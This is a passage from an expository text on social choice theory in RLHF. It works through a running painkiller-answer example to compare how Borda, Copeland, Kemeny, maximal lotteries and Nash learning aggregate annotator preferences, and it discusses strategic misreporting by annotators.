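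*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the result also depends on which pairs the annotators see. If nobody compares B with C, the model can fit the two remaining shares exactly, and A scores 0.08 higher than both B and C. If nobody compares A with C, C scores about 0.5 higher than A. A developer can therefore change the winner by changing which pairs annotators compare, even if their preferences stay the same.

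Borda has some merit. Only five of the 25 people rank C last, while seven rank A last, and Halpern and colleagues say the rule rewards broadly acceptable outputs and penalises polarising ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason some models sound like "the safe average". That is plausible, but deliberate safety training could have the same effect, so a bland answer is weak evidence about the voting rule behind it.

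Borda can also pass over an option that most people rank first, which is harder to defend. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the example of five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green, while two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins with 7 points to blue's 6. Blue loses because the two red supporters rank it below green, which is nobody's first choice.

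### Majority labels produce Copeland's rule

The proof does not require p(y, z) to be a share. Suppose the developer first takes a majority vote on each pair and records 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The right-hand side of the equation is then y's number of head-to-head wins. The fitted rewards rank outputs by wins, which is Copeland's rule if no pair is tied. A has two wins, C has one and B has none, so training now favours A.

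Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, call this version Copeland RLHF. Many developers already use something like it without calling it that. According to Halpern and colleagues, prominent systems often reduce several labels to a majority vote and discard the minority labels as noise. This replaces one voting rule with another, though it looks like data cleaning.

The majority labels in the painkiller example are consistent (A above C above B), so the loss keeps falling as the gaps between the scores widen, and no finite scores minimise it. The usual remedy is to add a penalty on large rewards, λ/2 times the sum of their squares. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) derives the equation that the penalised scores satisfy. The penalty adds a multiple of r(y) to the left-hand side, which still rises with r(y), so the ranking by wins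 is unchanged.

Because Copeland's rule ignores margins, its choice of A is fragile. If one of the 13 people who prefer A to C changed her mind, C would have two wins and the highest reward. Borda's choice of C is steadier, because one person changing her mind would not overturn C's two-point lead.

### Does one label per comparison rescue RLHF?

Xiao and colleagues use the same mathematics to defend ordinary RLHF. They ask why it works so well in practice if it violates most of the majority conditions that social choice theorists care about. OpenAI's published procedure had annotators rank four to nine outputs per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. Xiao and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that annotators see only two outputs per prompt, which would leave no room for a cycle.

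Their own answer assumes that exactly one person labels each pair, because a second label on every comparison would double the cost. Each output's share of the labels for a pair is then already 0 or 1, so ordinary training coincides with Copeland RLHF. An output that wins all its comparisons gets the highest reward, even when the labels on the other outputs form a cycle.

The theorem holds, but the "majority" in it is the one person who labeled the pair. Suppose the company draws a person at random, separately, for each of the three painkiller comparisons. C wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.48 × 0.64, or about 31 percent. For A the probability is 0.52 × 0.52, or about 27 percent, and for B it is about 17 percent. In the remaining 25 percent of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three outputs get the same reward. So A is less likely than C to get the highest reward, even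 though most people prefer A to each alternative. If one annotator labels all three pairs consistently, the model learns that annotator's ranking.

The assumption also helps less once the reward model has to generalise. A company might collect one label on each of ten thousand similar questions about medicines. The reward model cannot learn a separate set of scores for every question, so it fits something close to the shares across all of them, which again results in the Borda count.

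The puzzle may have a more mundane explanation. Halpern and colleagues observe that methods of this kind have succeeded on tasks where evaluators largely agree. When people agree, the common voting rules produce the same result, so good performance on such tasks is little evidence of how RLHF handles evaluators who split 13 to 12.

### Near-copies of an output

A language model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose the sampled outputs include A′, a copy of A with one clumsy phrase, and all 25 people rank it directly below A. The Borda scores change as follows.

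| Outputs in the sample | A | B | C | Copy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 26 | 21 | 28 | – | C |
| A, B, C and A′ | 51 | 33 | 40 | 26 | A |
| A, B, C and B′ | 39 | 46 | 44 | 21 | B |

A gets 25 points for beating its own copy, while C gets only 12 from that copy, so the winner changes from C to A.

The last row of the table should trouble anyone who favours Condorcet's standard, even though they might welcome this result. In that row, the copy is B′, a slightly worse version of B, the short answer without warnings. B now wins, although it loses to both A and C head to head. A language model that tends to use one phrasing could cause this by accident.

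Procaccia and colleagues turned the problem into a formal requirement. Adding an output that is very close to an existing one should leave the pair with almost equal rewards and should barely change anyone else's. They proved that standard training fails this requirement, then proposed weighting the comparisons. Each output y gets a weight w(y), equal to the fraction of the whole space of possible outputs that lies closer to y than to any other output in the sample. The weighted loss is

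−Σ w(y) w(z) p(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²,

where the first sum runs over pairs of outputs and the second over single outputs. An output in a crowded region represents little of the space and therefore counts for little. In Procaccia and colleagues' illustration, the space is a square with outputs at three of its corners, and the output at the top right has a weight of 0.375. When they add a near-copy a short way along the top edge, the two together have a weight of 0.42, and the weights of the other two outputs hardly move.

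In the painkiller example, the repair gives B and C a third of the space each and divides the remaining third equally between A and A′. If people split evenly between A and A′, the weighted average scores (counting each output as tied with itself) are 0.54 for C and 0.51 for A, the same as without the copy. Ordinary training would rank A above C once there were five such copies, by 88.5 points to 88. But if all 25 people prefer A to A′, the repair fails and the copy still changes the winner, with weighted scores of 0.60 for A and 0.54 for C.

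This does not contradict the proof. Procaccia and colleagues assume that each person's reward changes smoothly with distance and that people choose between outputs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so two very similar outputs should split opinion almost evenly. A small flaw violates these assumptions if every reader notices it.

The developer also has to choose a measure of similarity. Usually this means converting each output into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring the distance between the lists. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method spares developers the work of finding duplicates but requires them to define what counts as close. In the painkiller case, a measure based mostly on wording could place "400 milligrams" beside "4,000 milligrams" and treat a dangerous answer as a near-copy of a safe one.

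Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary training, descriptions about romance earned the highest average reward, but descriptions about art did once near-copies were added to the dataset. With the weighted loss, the averages stayed roughly the same when the near-copies were added. The experiment shows that the failure can occur in a trained neural network. It is weak evidence of how often the failure occurs, as they acknowledge, because ordinary descriptions of Paris may not fall into such separate categories. The theorem also needs many comparisons of every pair, but in practice each output often appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar outputs first, which would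 again require a measure of similarity.

### Outputs that everybody prefers

When training can set each output's score independently, it at least satisfies unanimity. If everyone prefers one output to another, the preferred output has the higher Borda score and gets the higher reward. But a real reward model calculates its scores from features of the text, so training cannot adjust one score without changing others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that, under this constraint, training can fail to give the higher reward to the output everyone prefers.

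They studied a simple design in which the developer takes fixed features from a pretrained language model and learns only a weight for each. The reward is the weighted sum of the features. To illustrate their argument, suppose two of the features are detail and clarity. Two thirds of the annotators value both equally, while the other third dislike detail and do not care about clarity. Three outputs have the following features.

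| Output | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 |

The larger group ranks the outputs in this order, and the smaller group ranks them in reverse. The best fit spaces the three rewards evenly. The detail scores of 2, 1 and 0 are already evenly spaced, so clarity gets a weight of zero.

We can extend the example by adding a very close copy of each output. The copy of the third output is slightly less detailed than the original, and its gain in clarity is twice its loss in detail. Everyone prefers this copy to the original, because the larger group values the added clarity more than the lost detail and the smaller group prefers less detail. But the fitted reward depends almost entirely on detail, so it ranks the copy below the original.

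Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute this failure to a limit on the size of the feature weights. When annotators disagree about a pair, the loss penalises a large reward gap in either direction, which limits how large the weights can grow. Within that limit, training mainly fits the comparisons that reduce the loss most, which are those that are numerous or involve large differences in features. A unanimous preference between two nearly identical outputs involves a tiny difference, so training can get it wrong with little increase in loss. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a fixed limit on the weights can cause the same failure with only one annotator, so disagreement matters mainly because it creates such a limit.

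Switching to another convex loss would not help, because the proof by Ge and colleagues covers a broad family of them. Training on majority labels would not help either. Ge and colleagues prove that majority labels restore the majority's ranking whenever some weighting of the features can express it, but that every linear rule using only majority verdicts violates unanimity on some profile. Xiao and colleagues' proven guarantee for Copeland RLHF therefore depends on scores that are free to vary, not restricted to a weighting of the features.

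Ge and colleagues propose an alternative that builds the ranking from the top down. It considers only rankings that some set of feature weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the outputs that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the most head-to-head wins. It then fixes that choice and fills each later place in the same way. A computer can check each step quickly with linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. The rule reproduces the majority ranking when the features allow it, and it puts an output first if more than half of the voters do. Raising the winner on a voter's ballot never makes it lose.

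Ge and colleagues present this as theory and do not claim that it outperforms existing training. Applying the rule requires knowing which option the majority prefers in each pair and which preferences are unanimous. A sample of annotators can show majority preferences fairly well, but it is less reliable for unanimity, because one careless click makes a unanimous preference look contested and a small sample can make a contested one look unanimous.

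More flexible reward models do not remove the problem either. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. They prove the same for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one, given suitable limits on the parameters. Their polynomial construction needs only three voters, but the number of outputs grows with the degree, from 8 for degree two to 112 for degree ten.

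It is less clear how much harm this does. In both teams' constructions, the two misordered outputs are almost identical, so users would lose little from the mistake. Large groups of annotators are also seldom unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy reply that unanimity is much more common when the voters are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. One response could then be both more helpful and less toxic than another and still receive a lower reward, which would embarrass any developer who claimed to train on those principles.

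The proposed remedy is to change the data. A linear reward respects unanimity, under some further assumptions, if the comparisons point equally often in every direction of the feature space and all involve differences of the same size. Real datasets are nothing like this, but developers could bring them closer by selecting or reweighting comparisons. Even if the data met these conditions, the reward could contradict the majority's ranking.

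### Designing a loss for a chosen voting rule

If the loss determines the voting rule, a developer could choose the rule first and design a loss to match. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) attempts this for Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual pairwise preferences, and it always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the painkiller example, the ranking A, C, B contradicts 33 preferences and C, A, B contradicts 34, so Kemeny's rule puts A first.

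Counting contradictions is awkward for a neural network, because the count jumps when two scores cross and is flat everywhere else, so it gives training no slope to follow. An and colleagues smooth out the jump. Their Soft Kemeny loss for one comparison is

σ(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) / τ).

The loss is near 0 when the scores agree with the annotator and near 1 when they disagree. As τ shrinks towards zero, the total loss approaches a count of the annotator choices that the scores contradict. An and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the best-fitting scores then approach a Kemeny ranking, or the best ranking that the reward model can express. However, a very small τ makes training difficult because the loss is almost flat for any pair with a clear gap in scores, even if the pair is in the wrong order.

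Soft Copeland uses a score that levels off at 1 for a clear win and −1 for a clear loss, plus a penalty on large gaps:

−y · tanh[β(σ(d/τ) − ½)] + (λ/2)d².

In this formula, d is the gap between the two scores, y is 1 or −1 depending on which output the annotator preferred, and β (unrelated to the β above) controls how sharply the score levels off. The supporting theorems are weaker than the name suggests. One shows that the loss favours the correct order for a single pair. The other takes the rewards as fixed and shows that the smoothed score counts their wins and losses. Neither shows that the rewards that minimise the total loss follow Copeland's rule.

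In two extreme cases, minimising the loss produces a Borda or a Kemeny ranking. If the penalty is very heavy, all the gaps stay small, the levelling-off never takes effect, and the minimising scores rank outputs by Borda score. If the levelling-off is very sharp, the total loss depends on the margin of every correctly ordered pair, which is Kemeny's criterion. Copeland and Kemeny both elect a Condorcet winner when one exists, so a test on profiles that have one would not distinguish the two rules.

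An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial preferences among five, seven or nine options, with one freely adjustable score per option. Some preferences followed a consistent order, some were nearly tied, and some formed cycles. Soft Copeland generally found the Copeland winner when there was a stable majority, but was erratic near ties. Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than the standard loss did. In another test, which mixed several hidden groups with different preferences, Soft Kemeny always chose the Condorcet winner when one existed, while the standard loss often missed it.

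It is hard to explain why the standard loss ended up far from the Kemeny ranking even when the preferences followed a consistent order. Borda and Kemeny should agree in that case if a larger difference in quality makes a preference more likely, as in most such simulations. The discrepancy may come from sampling noise or from how An and colleagues ran the training. If so, the experiments overstate the standard loss's disadvantage.

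The guarantees assume unlimited data, and An and colleagues did not study the effects of training a language model on the resulting rewards. They also say that Soft Kemeny respects unanimity, which is true of Kemeny's rule when each output's score can be set independently. Ge and colleagues had already shown that Kemeny's rule loses this property when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features.

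## Majority cycles and lotteries over outputs

Every loss discussed so far produces one score per output, and no set of scores can represent a majority cycle. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a reward matching all three preferences would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible however large the neural network.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that cycles are the only obstacle of this kind. If there are no ties and no cycles, the majority preferences rank the outputs from best to worst, and any scores that follow this ranking represent them. Ordinary training may still fail to find such scores, as it does in the painkiller example.

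To check whether a majority cycle exists, we only need to look for cycles among three outputs. Suppose a longer cycle starts with A beating B and B beating C. If C beats A, these three form a cycle. If A beats C, we can drop B and still have a cycle, and repeating this eventually leaves a cycle of three.

### How often cycles occur

Most estimates of how often majority cycles occur come from random models of preference. For three outputs, Liu and colleagues randomly drew the share of a population holding each of the six possible rankings, and about 6 percent of the draws gave a cycle. The figure is about 9 percent if each member of a very large population instead picks one of the six rankings at random.

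Liu and colleagues also proved that, with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of outputs grows. A cycle among poor outputs would do little harm if there were a Condorcet winner, an output that beats every other by majority. But the probability that one exists also falls towards zero, roughly as 1/√n for three annotators and n outputs, and almost as fast as 1/n for a large odd number of annotators. This holds even if some outputs are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits.

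The near-certainty of cycles depends heavily on the model's assumption that each annotator in effect gives every output an independent random score, so someone who likes one short answer is no more likely to like another. Real preferences are probably more orderly. If each person had an ideal answer length and preferred answers closer to it, as in the case where majority rule escapes Arrow's theorem, no cycle would arise however many outputs they compared. Liu and colleagues let a minority of annotators have any rankings, but most must still follow the random model.

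Existing measurements do not show how often people's preferences among a chatbot's answers form a majority cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, but the options were whole models and the "voters" were measures such as accuracy, running time and output length. The search also covered every set of three measures, which made a cycle easier to find. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) used a dataset of cyclic preferences among outputs, but the dataset's creators built the cycles by switching criteria from one pair to the next, so that honesty might decide one comparison and helpfulness another.

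Ordinary RLHF data are badly suited to answering that question. With one random label per pair, even the painkiller profile, which has no cycle, looks cyclic a quarter of the time. A proper count would need many labels on all three pairs. A developer would need about 2,500 labels on a pair to be reasonably sure that a 52–48 split in the sample reflects a majority in the population.

### The maximal lottery

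If every output loses to some other output in a majority vote, a developer can choose among several outputs at random. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends setting the probabilities with a rule that Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. The rule starts from the matrix of majority margins, in which each entry is the number of people who prefer the row's option minus the number who prefer the column's. The matrix for the painkiller profile is shown below.

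| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −7 |
| C | −1 | +7 | 0 |

We can read the matrix as a game. Two players each pick an option without seeing the other's choice, and the first player wins the number of points in the matrix (a negative number is a loss). Whatever one player wins, the other loses, which makes it a zero-sum game. Players may also randomise. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p that does not lose on average against any opponent. If M(y, z) is the margin of y over z, this means

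Σ p(y) M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every option z,

where the sum runs over the options y. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one such lottery exists, and linear programming finds it quickly.

In the painkiller example, a player who always picks A scores 0 against A and +1 against B or C, and so never loses. Any lottery that sometimes picks B or C loses on average to an opponent who always picks A. The maximal lottery therefore gives A probability 1, even though A wins each majority by only one person in 25. The same reasoning applies to every Condorcet winner, so the rule has a Condorcet efficiency of 100 percent.

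Now suppose one of the five people who rank the options C, A, B swaps her last two. B now beats A by 13 to 12, A still beats C by 13 to 12, and C still beats B by 16 to 9, so the majorities form a cycle with margins of 1, 1 and 7. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two:

- A gets 7/9, because C beats B by 7.
- B gets 1/9, because A beats C by 1.
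- C gets 1/9, because B beats A by 1.

Against an opponent who always picks B, A loses by 1 seven times in nine and C wins by 7 once in nine, so the gains and losses cancel. They also cancel against an opponent who always picks A or always picks C. C has the only large victory but a small share because that victory helps A most. It means that a player who picks B, the one option that beats A, risks a large loss to C.

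Liu and colleagues show that, with more options, the lottery picks only from the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it. The lottery can exclude some members of that group. In one of their examples, four outputs form a cycle, but the lottery gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth a probability of zero.

The rule also avoids one of the Borda count's main weaknesses, which is that removing a losing option can change the winner. If the company removes option B from the original painkiller profile, the Borda winner changes from C to A, even though B would not have won. If an option has zero probability in a maximal lottery, removing it leaves the lottery maximal, because the lottery still does not lose to anything that remains.

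According to *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026), maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting rule that satisfies two consistency conditions. Roughly, if two groups would each choose the same lottery, they must also choose it when they vote together, and replacing an option with several similar ones must not change the probabilities of the other options. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, note that the original proof used the fraction of the population holding each preference instead of a list of voters, which makes it harder to compare with other results. The uniqueness result is a reason to use maximal lotteries only if one wants both conditions to hold.

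### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model has too many possible outputs to list in a matrix. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, trains a model to play the game instead. Developers first fit a preference model, which takes a prompt and two outputs and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. The preference model can represent a cycle because it doesn't score each output separately.

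They then use self-play to train a policy to produce outputs that people would prefer to those of its own current or earlier versions. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Halpern and colleagues explain that, for one prompt with finitely many outputs and no penalty for moving away from the original model, the equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery.

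In practice there usually is such a penalty, and it can change the winner. Suppose the original model gives the three painkiller answers equal probability and the penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. At equilibrium, each answer's probability is proportional to

exp((1/λ) Σ p(z) m(y, z)),

where m is the margin as a share of the 25 people, so a margin of one person is 0.04. Solving this for the original profile gives the following probabilities.

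| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 18% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 1% | 2% |

With the strongest of these penalties, the most likely answer is C, the Borda winner, because B keeps enough probability that C gains more from its large victory over B than A gains from its two narrow victories. Nash learning therefore reliably elects the Condorcet winner only when the penalty is small compared with the majorities.

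### An urn in place of a matrix

Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, approximate a maximal lottery without a preference model or a table of margins. They start with an urn of balls, each labelled with an option. In each round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls, and the option she prefers becomes the collective decision. She relabels the losing ball with the winning option and returns both balls to the urn. Occasionally, a randomly drawn ball gets a random label, so that an option that has vanished by chance can come back. Over many rounds, the frequencies of the decisions approximate a maximal lottery.

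In *Adaptive Preference Aggregation*, Heymann (2025) replaces the urn with a neural network. The network takes the available information about a user and returns a number of balls for each option, so different kinds of user can have different lotteries. At each step, the method samples a user and draws two options in proportion to the network's current numbers, and the user picks the one they prefer. The method then adjusts the network towards one more ball for the winner and one fewer for the loser. Since options with more balls are drawn more often, annotators spend less time on outputs that have few balls left.

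If the preferences contain a cycle, the contents of the urn may never settle. When option A becomes more common, the option that beats A gains, and its rise then helps the option that beats it. The average over time still converges, so Heymann trains a second network to predict the average of the first network's outputs.

The test used artificial data. Users and options were points on a plane, each user preferred the nearest option, and the algorithm knew only which square of a grid a user was in. Over five runs, users preferred the method's choice 50 percent of the time when the alternative came from an exactly computed maximal lottery for their square, which is the best possible result against such a lottery. The method won 62 to 78 percent of comparisons against Borda winners, but this measure favoured the lottery, which is designed to win comparisons. The reported results seem to indicate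 that the Borda opponent was a single option for all users. If so, some of the advantage came from personalisation. Heymann describes a test at scale as future work, so the method has not yet been shown to work for training a language model.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

A policy that wins comparisons may not make people better off, because comparisons leave out strength of preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured the possible loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. A method's distortion is the best average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 means no utility is lost, and a distortion of 3 means people may get only a third of what was possible.

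They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person picks x over y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))). The larger η is, the more reliably people pick the output with higher utility. At η = 5, people pick the better output 99 percent of the time when the difference in utility is 1, the largest possible, but only 62 percent of the time when it is 0.1. How often people make mistakes therefore gives some information about how strong their preferences are.

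Even with unlimited data, this information is incomplete. Let η be 5, and suppose 20 percent of people value output X at 1 and every other output at 0. The remaining 80 percent value X at 0 and every other output at 0.1. People then prefer X to any other output almost exactly half the time, and they split evenly on every other pair. X has an average utility of 0.2 and the others have 0.08, but no rule can identify X when every comparison is a tie. This happens because σ flattens as preferences get stronger. The minority's preferences are ten times as strong as the majority's, but they move choices only about four times as far from 50 percent.

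Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes one comparison and there are many outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

Nash learning achieves this guarantee. Its equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Because σ lies between two straight lines over the relevant range, winning half the comparisons with that policy means the equilibrium policy's average utility is lower by at most a factor of D.

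Reward learning gives a weaker guarantee. The Borda winner does well against the average output, so the proof has to compare the winner with the average and then the average with the best output. Together, these two comparisons square the factor in the guarantee.

| η | Best possible guarantee (Nash learning) | Upper bound for reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
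| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for reward learning may be better than the values in the last column. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound for it grows only linearly. When η is large, the bound is about η, which is twice the best possible value, so it is unclear whether the real gap between the methods is a factor of two or much more.

The gap can widen sharply when the policy has to stay close to the original model. Suppose annotators nearly always compare outputs with C, but the original model almost never produces C. The policy must then mostly produce A or B, whose rewards depend almost entirely on how each compared with C. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which a tiny minority that loves B gives it the higher reward, although A has far more average utility. Reward learning's distortion then grows exponentially with η, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same.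 The construction requires annotators to compare a very different mix of outputs from the one the original model produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward learning can do when the two mixes match.

These results favour Nash learning, but they assume that people make random mistakes, which become rarer as their preferences get stronger. The older version of the theory assumes that people always pick the output they prefer. Under that assumption, Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule that picks a single winner have infinite distortion, and plurality is the best rule without randomisation. Gölz and colleagues consider that result unnatural, and plurality does pick the short answer without warnings in the painkiller example. But the newer assumption is doubtful too, because the annotators Ghafouri and colleagues studied were inconsistent in systematic ways. The theory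 also has to put everyone's utilities on a common scale, which needs the same ethical justification as it did for Harsanyi.

### Objections to the lottery

With randomisation, two people who ask the same question may get different treatment. Language models already vary their wording, but the lottery would vary whether the answer includes a warning. In the cyclic version of the painkiller profile, one user in nine would get the short answer without warnings, which 12 of the 25 people rank last. The company could rule that answer out before the vote, but then it would be deciding part of the question itself. Randomising seems fair when the options in a majority cycle differ only in tone or style, but it is much harder to justify when one of them could hurt someone.

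When there is a Condorcet winner, the size of the winner's majorities doesn't affect the lottery, so a victory by 13 to 12 counts as much as one by 25 to 0. The lottery is therefore as fragile as Copeland's rule, and one person switching from A to C would change the output from always A to always C. The same reversal would happen if a preference model put support for A over C at 49 percent instead of 52.

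Nash learning mixes outputs only when there is no Condorcet winner, so a permanent minority can still lose on every prompt. This limits Liu and colleagues' case that it preserves minority preferences, which rests on the fact that a policy mixing several outputs does not collapse into one. Even in a cycle, an option's probability does not match its support. B's share of 1/9 depends on the margin between A and C, and if A beat C by five votes instead of one, B's share would rise to 5/13 without anyone ranking B higher. A developer who wanted probabilities to match support could pick one person at random and follow her first choice. In the painkiller example, that would produce the answer without warnings 36 percent of the time.

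Copies cause less trouble for the lottery than for the Borda count. Adding A′ or B′, the slightly worse copies from the earlier example, leaves A with probability 1, whereas each changed the Borda winner. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies are harmless in general but that near-copies can change the lottery however close they are. If a bare majority prefers a reworded A to the original and the two fare equally against everything else, the reworded version takes all of A's probability, but users would hardly notice. Adding a version of C with one clumsy phrase removed could matter more. If the edit leads just one of the 13 people who prefer A to C to rank the new version above A, the new version beats every other answer, and the assistant asks who will take the drug instead of giving the full answer.

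## Manipulation: who can gain by misreporting

So far we have assumed that all 25 people rank the painkiller answers honestly. Under several voting rules, a few of them could lie to get a result they prefer.

The Borda count picks C (asking who will take the drug) with 28 points, against 26 for A and 21 for B. Eight people rank the options A, C, B, so they get their second choice. If two of them report A, B, C instead, C drops to 26 points and ties with A, and A wins the tie. Neither person could have done this alone, because C would still have led by 27 to 26.

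The trick can also backfire if too many people try it, because B gains every point that C loses. If six of the eight lied, B would win with 27 points, even though all eight like it least. The trick works only with two to five liars, so the eight have to know roughly how the others voted and agree on who will lie. If one of the five people who rank the options C, A, B then responds to two liars by reporting C, B, A, A drops to 25 points and C wins again. In iterative voting, such moves and countermoves are part of the procedure.

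### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard proved in 1973, and Mark Satterthwaite independently in 1975, that no reasonable voting rule can remove every incentive for such lies. Their theorem covers rules that accept any ranking from each voter and pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule, and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter always gets her favourite among the options that can win.

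The theorem does not apply to majority voting between two options, where voting for the option you like less can only help it win. With three or more options, the theorem guarantees that under any non-dictatorial rule some voter can gain by misreporting in some profile, but it does not show how common such profiles are. In the painkiller profile, no one acting alone can manipulate the Borda count. But if one of the eight people sincerely ranked the options A, B, C, any of the other seven could make A win by telling the same lie.

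We can derive the theorem from Arrow's. Take a strategyproof rule and ignore any options that can never win. Suppose A wins, and one voter then changes her ballot without moving anything from below A to above it. A must still win. If B won instead, there would be two possibilities:

- She ranked B above A on the old ballot. Then someone whose true ranking was the old ballot would gain by submitting the new one.
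- She ranked A above B on the old ballot, and therefore on the new one too. Then someone whose true ranking was the new ballot would gain by submitting the old one.

Both contradict strategyproofness. An option everyone ranks first must therefore win, because we can start from any profile where it wins and move it to the top of every ballot.

We can now build a collective ranking by comparing options in pairs. To compare A with B, we move both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order of the two, and see which one wins. No third option can win, because it would still win after we put A first on every ballot, where A must win. By the same argument about changing ballots, the result depends only on how each voter orders A and B, and the comparisons never form a cycle. The collective ranking therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions, so it has a dictator, and the dictator's favourite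 also wins under the original rule.

In 1977 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise her expected utility by misreporting, for any utilities consistent with her ranking. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules that use only one voter's ballot and rules that only choose between two fixed options. When there are at least three options, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that never picks an option if everyone prefers some other one. It draws one voter, with probabilities fixed in advance, and picks her favourite.

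### How exposed each rule is in the painkiller profile

The maximal lottery is not a random dictatorship, so someone must be able to manipulate it. Here, one of the five people who rank the options C, A, B can manipulate it. If she is honest, the lottery gives A for certain. If she reports C, B, A, she creates the majority cycle from the previous section, and the lottery gives A with probability 7/9 and B and C with probability 1/9 each. She gains if she values A at less than the average of her values for B and C.

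The table gives the smallest group that can gain under each rule, counting only groups in which every member is better off.

| Rule | Honest result | Smallest group that gains | Result after misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | B | 1 | A |
| Borda count | C | 2 | A |
| Approval of the top two | C | 2 | A |
| Copeland | A | none | – |
| STV | A | none | – |
| Maximal lottery | A | 1 | mostly A, sometimes B or C |
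| Random dictatorship | A 32%, B 36%, C 32% | 2 | C more likely |

Plurality is the easiest to manipulate. One person who ranks the options C, A, B can vote for A instead of C, and A then ties with B and wins the tie-break. Under approval voting, two people who rank the options A, C, B can stop approving C, which hardly counts as lying.

No voter can gain by misreporting under Copeland's rule or STV here, because A is the Condorcet winner and the tie-break favours it. A voter who prefers C to A already ranks C above A, so she cannot change the result between those two, but she can make A lose to B. Under Copeland's rule, all three options would then score zero, so a single voter could get C elected this way if the tie-break favoured C. By the theorem, each of these rules also has other profiles in which a single voter can manipulate it.

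The last row shows that strategyproofness prevents individuals, but not groups, from gaining by misreporting. One person who ranks the options A, C, B and another who ranks them B, C, A could agree to name C. Each person's favourite becomes 4 percentage points less likely to win, but C becomes 8 points more likely. Both gain if each values C more than the average of her first and last choices.

### False labels in reward-model training

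Swapping B and C on a ballot corresponds to one false label in RLHF. An annotator who ranks the answers A, C, B compares B with C and clicks B, even though she prefers C. Two such labels reduce the share of people who prefer C to B from 64 percent to 56 percent. C's average across its two comparisons falls to 52 percent, the same as A's, so training gives the two answers equal rewards. A third false label puts A ahead. None of these labels involves A, so a developer who checked for bias only in comparisons that include A would find nothing wrong.

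This calculation assumes that everyone labels every pair. If each pair gets only one label and the reward model generalises across thousands of prompts, a few false labels will have little effect. To have much effect, an annotator would have to routinely mark down the strongest rival to the kind of answer she favours.

She can also exaggerate without reversing any preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a mild preference picks her preferred output only slightly more than half the time. If she picks it every time, her preference looks strong. She can exaggerate in similar ways in written opinions and in the training of a proxy agent.

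*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model of this problem in which each of k labelers has a reward function that is a weighted sum of known features. Each labeler compares a fixed set of n pairs, and a strategic labeler answers as if she had different weights. She cares about the final system's behaviour, not about the reward model.

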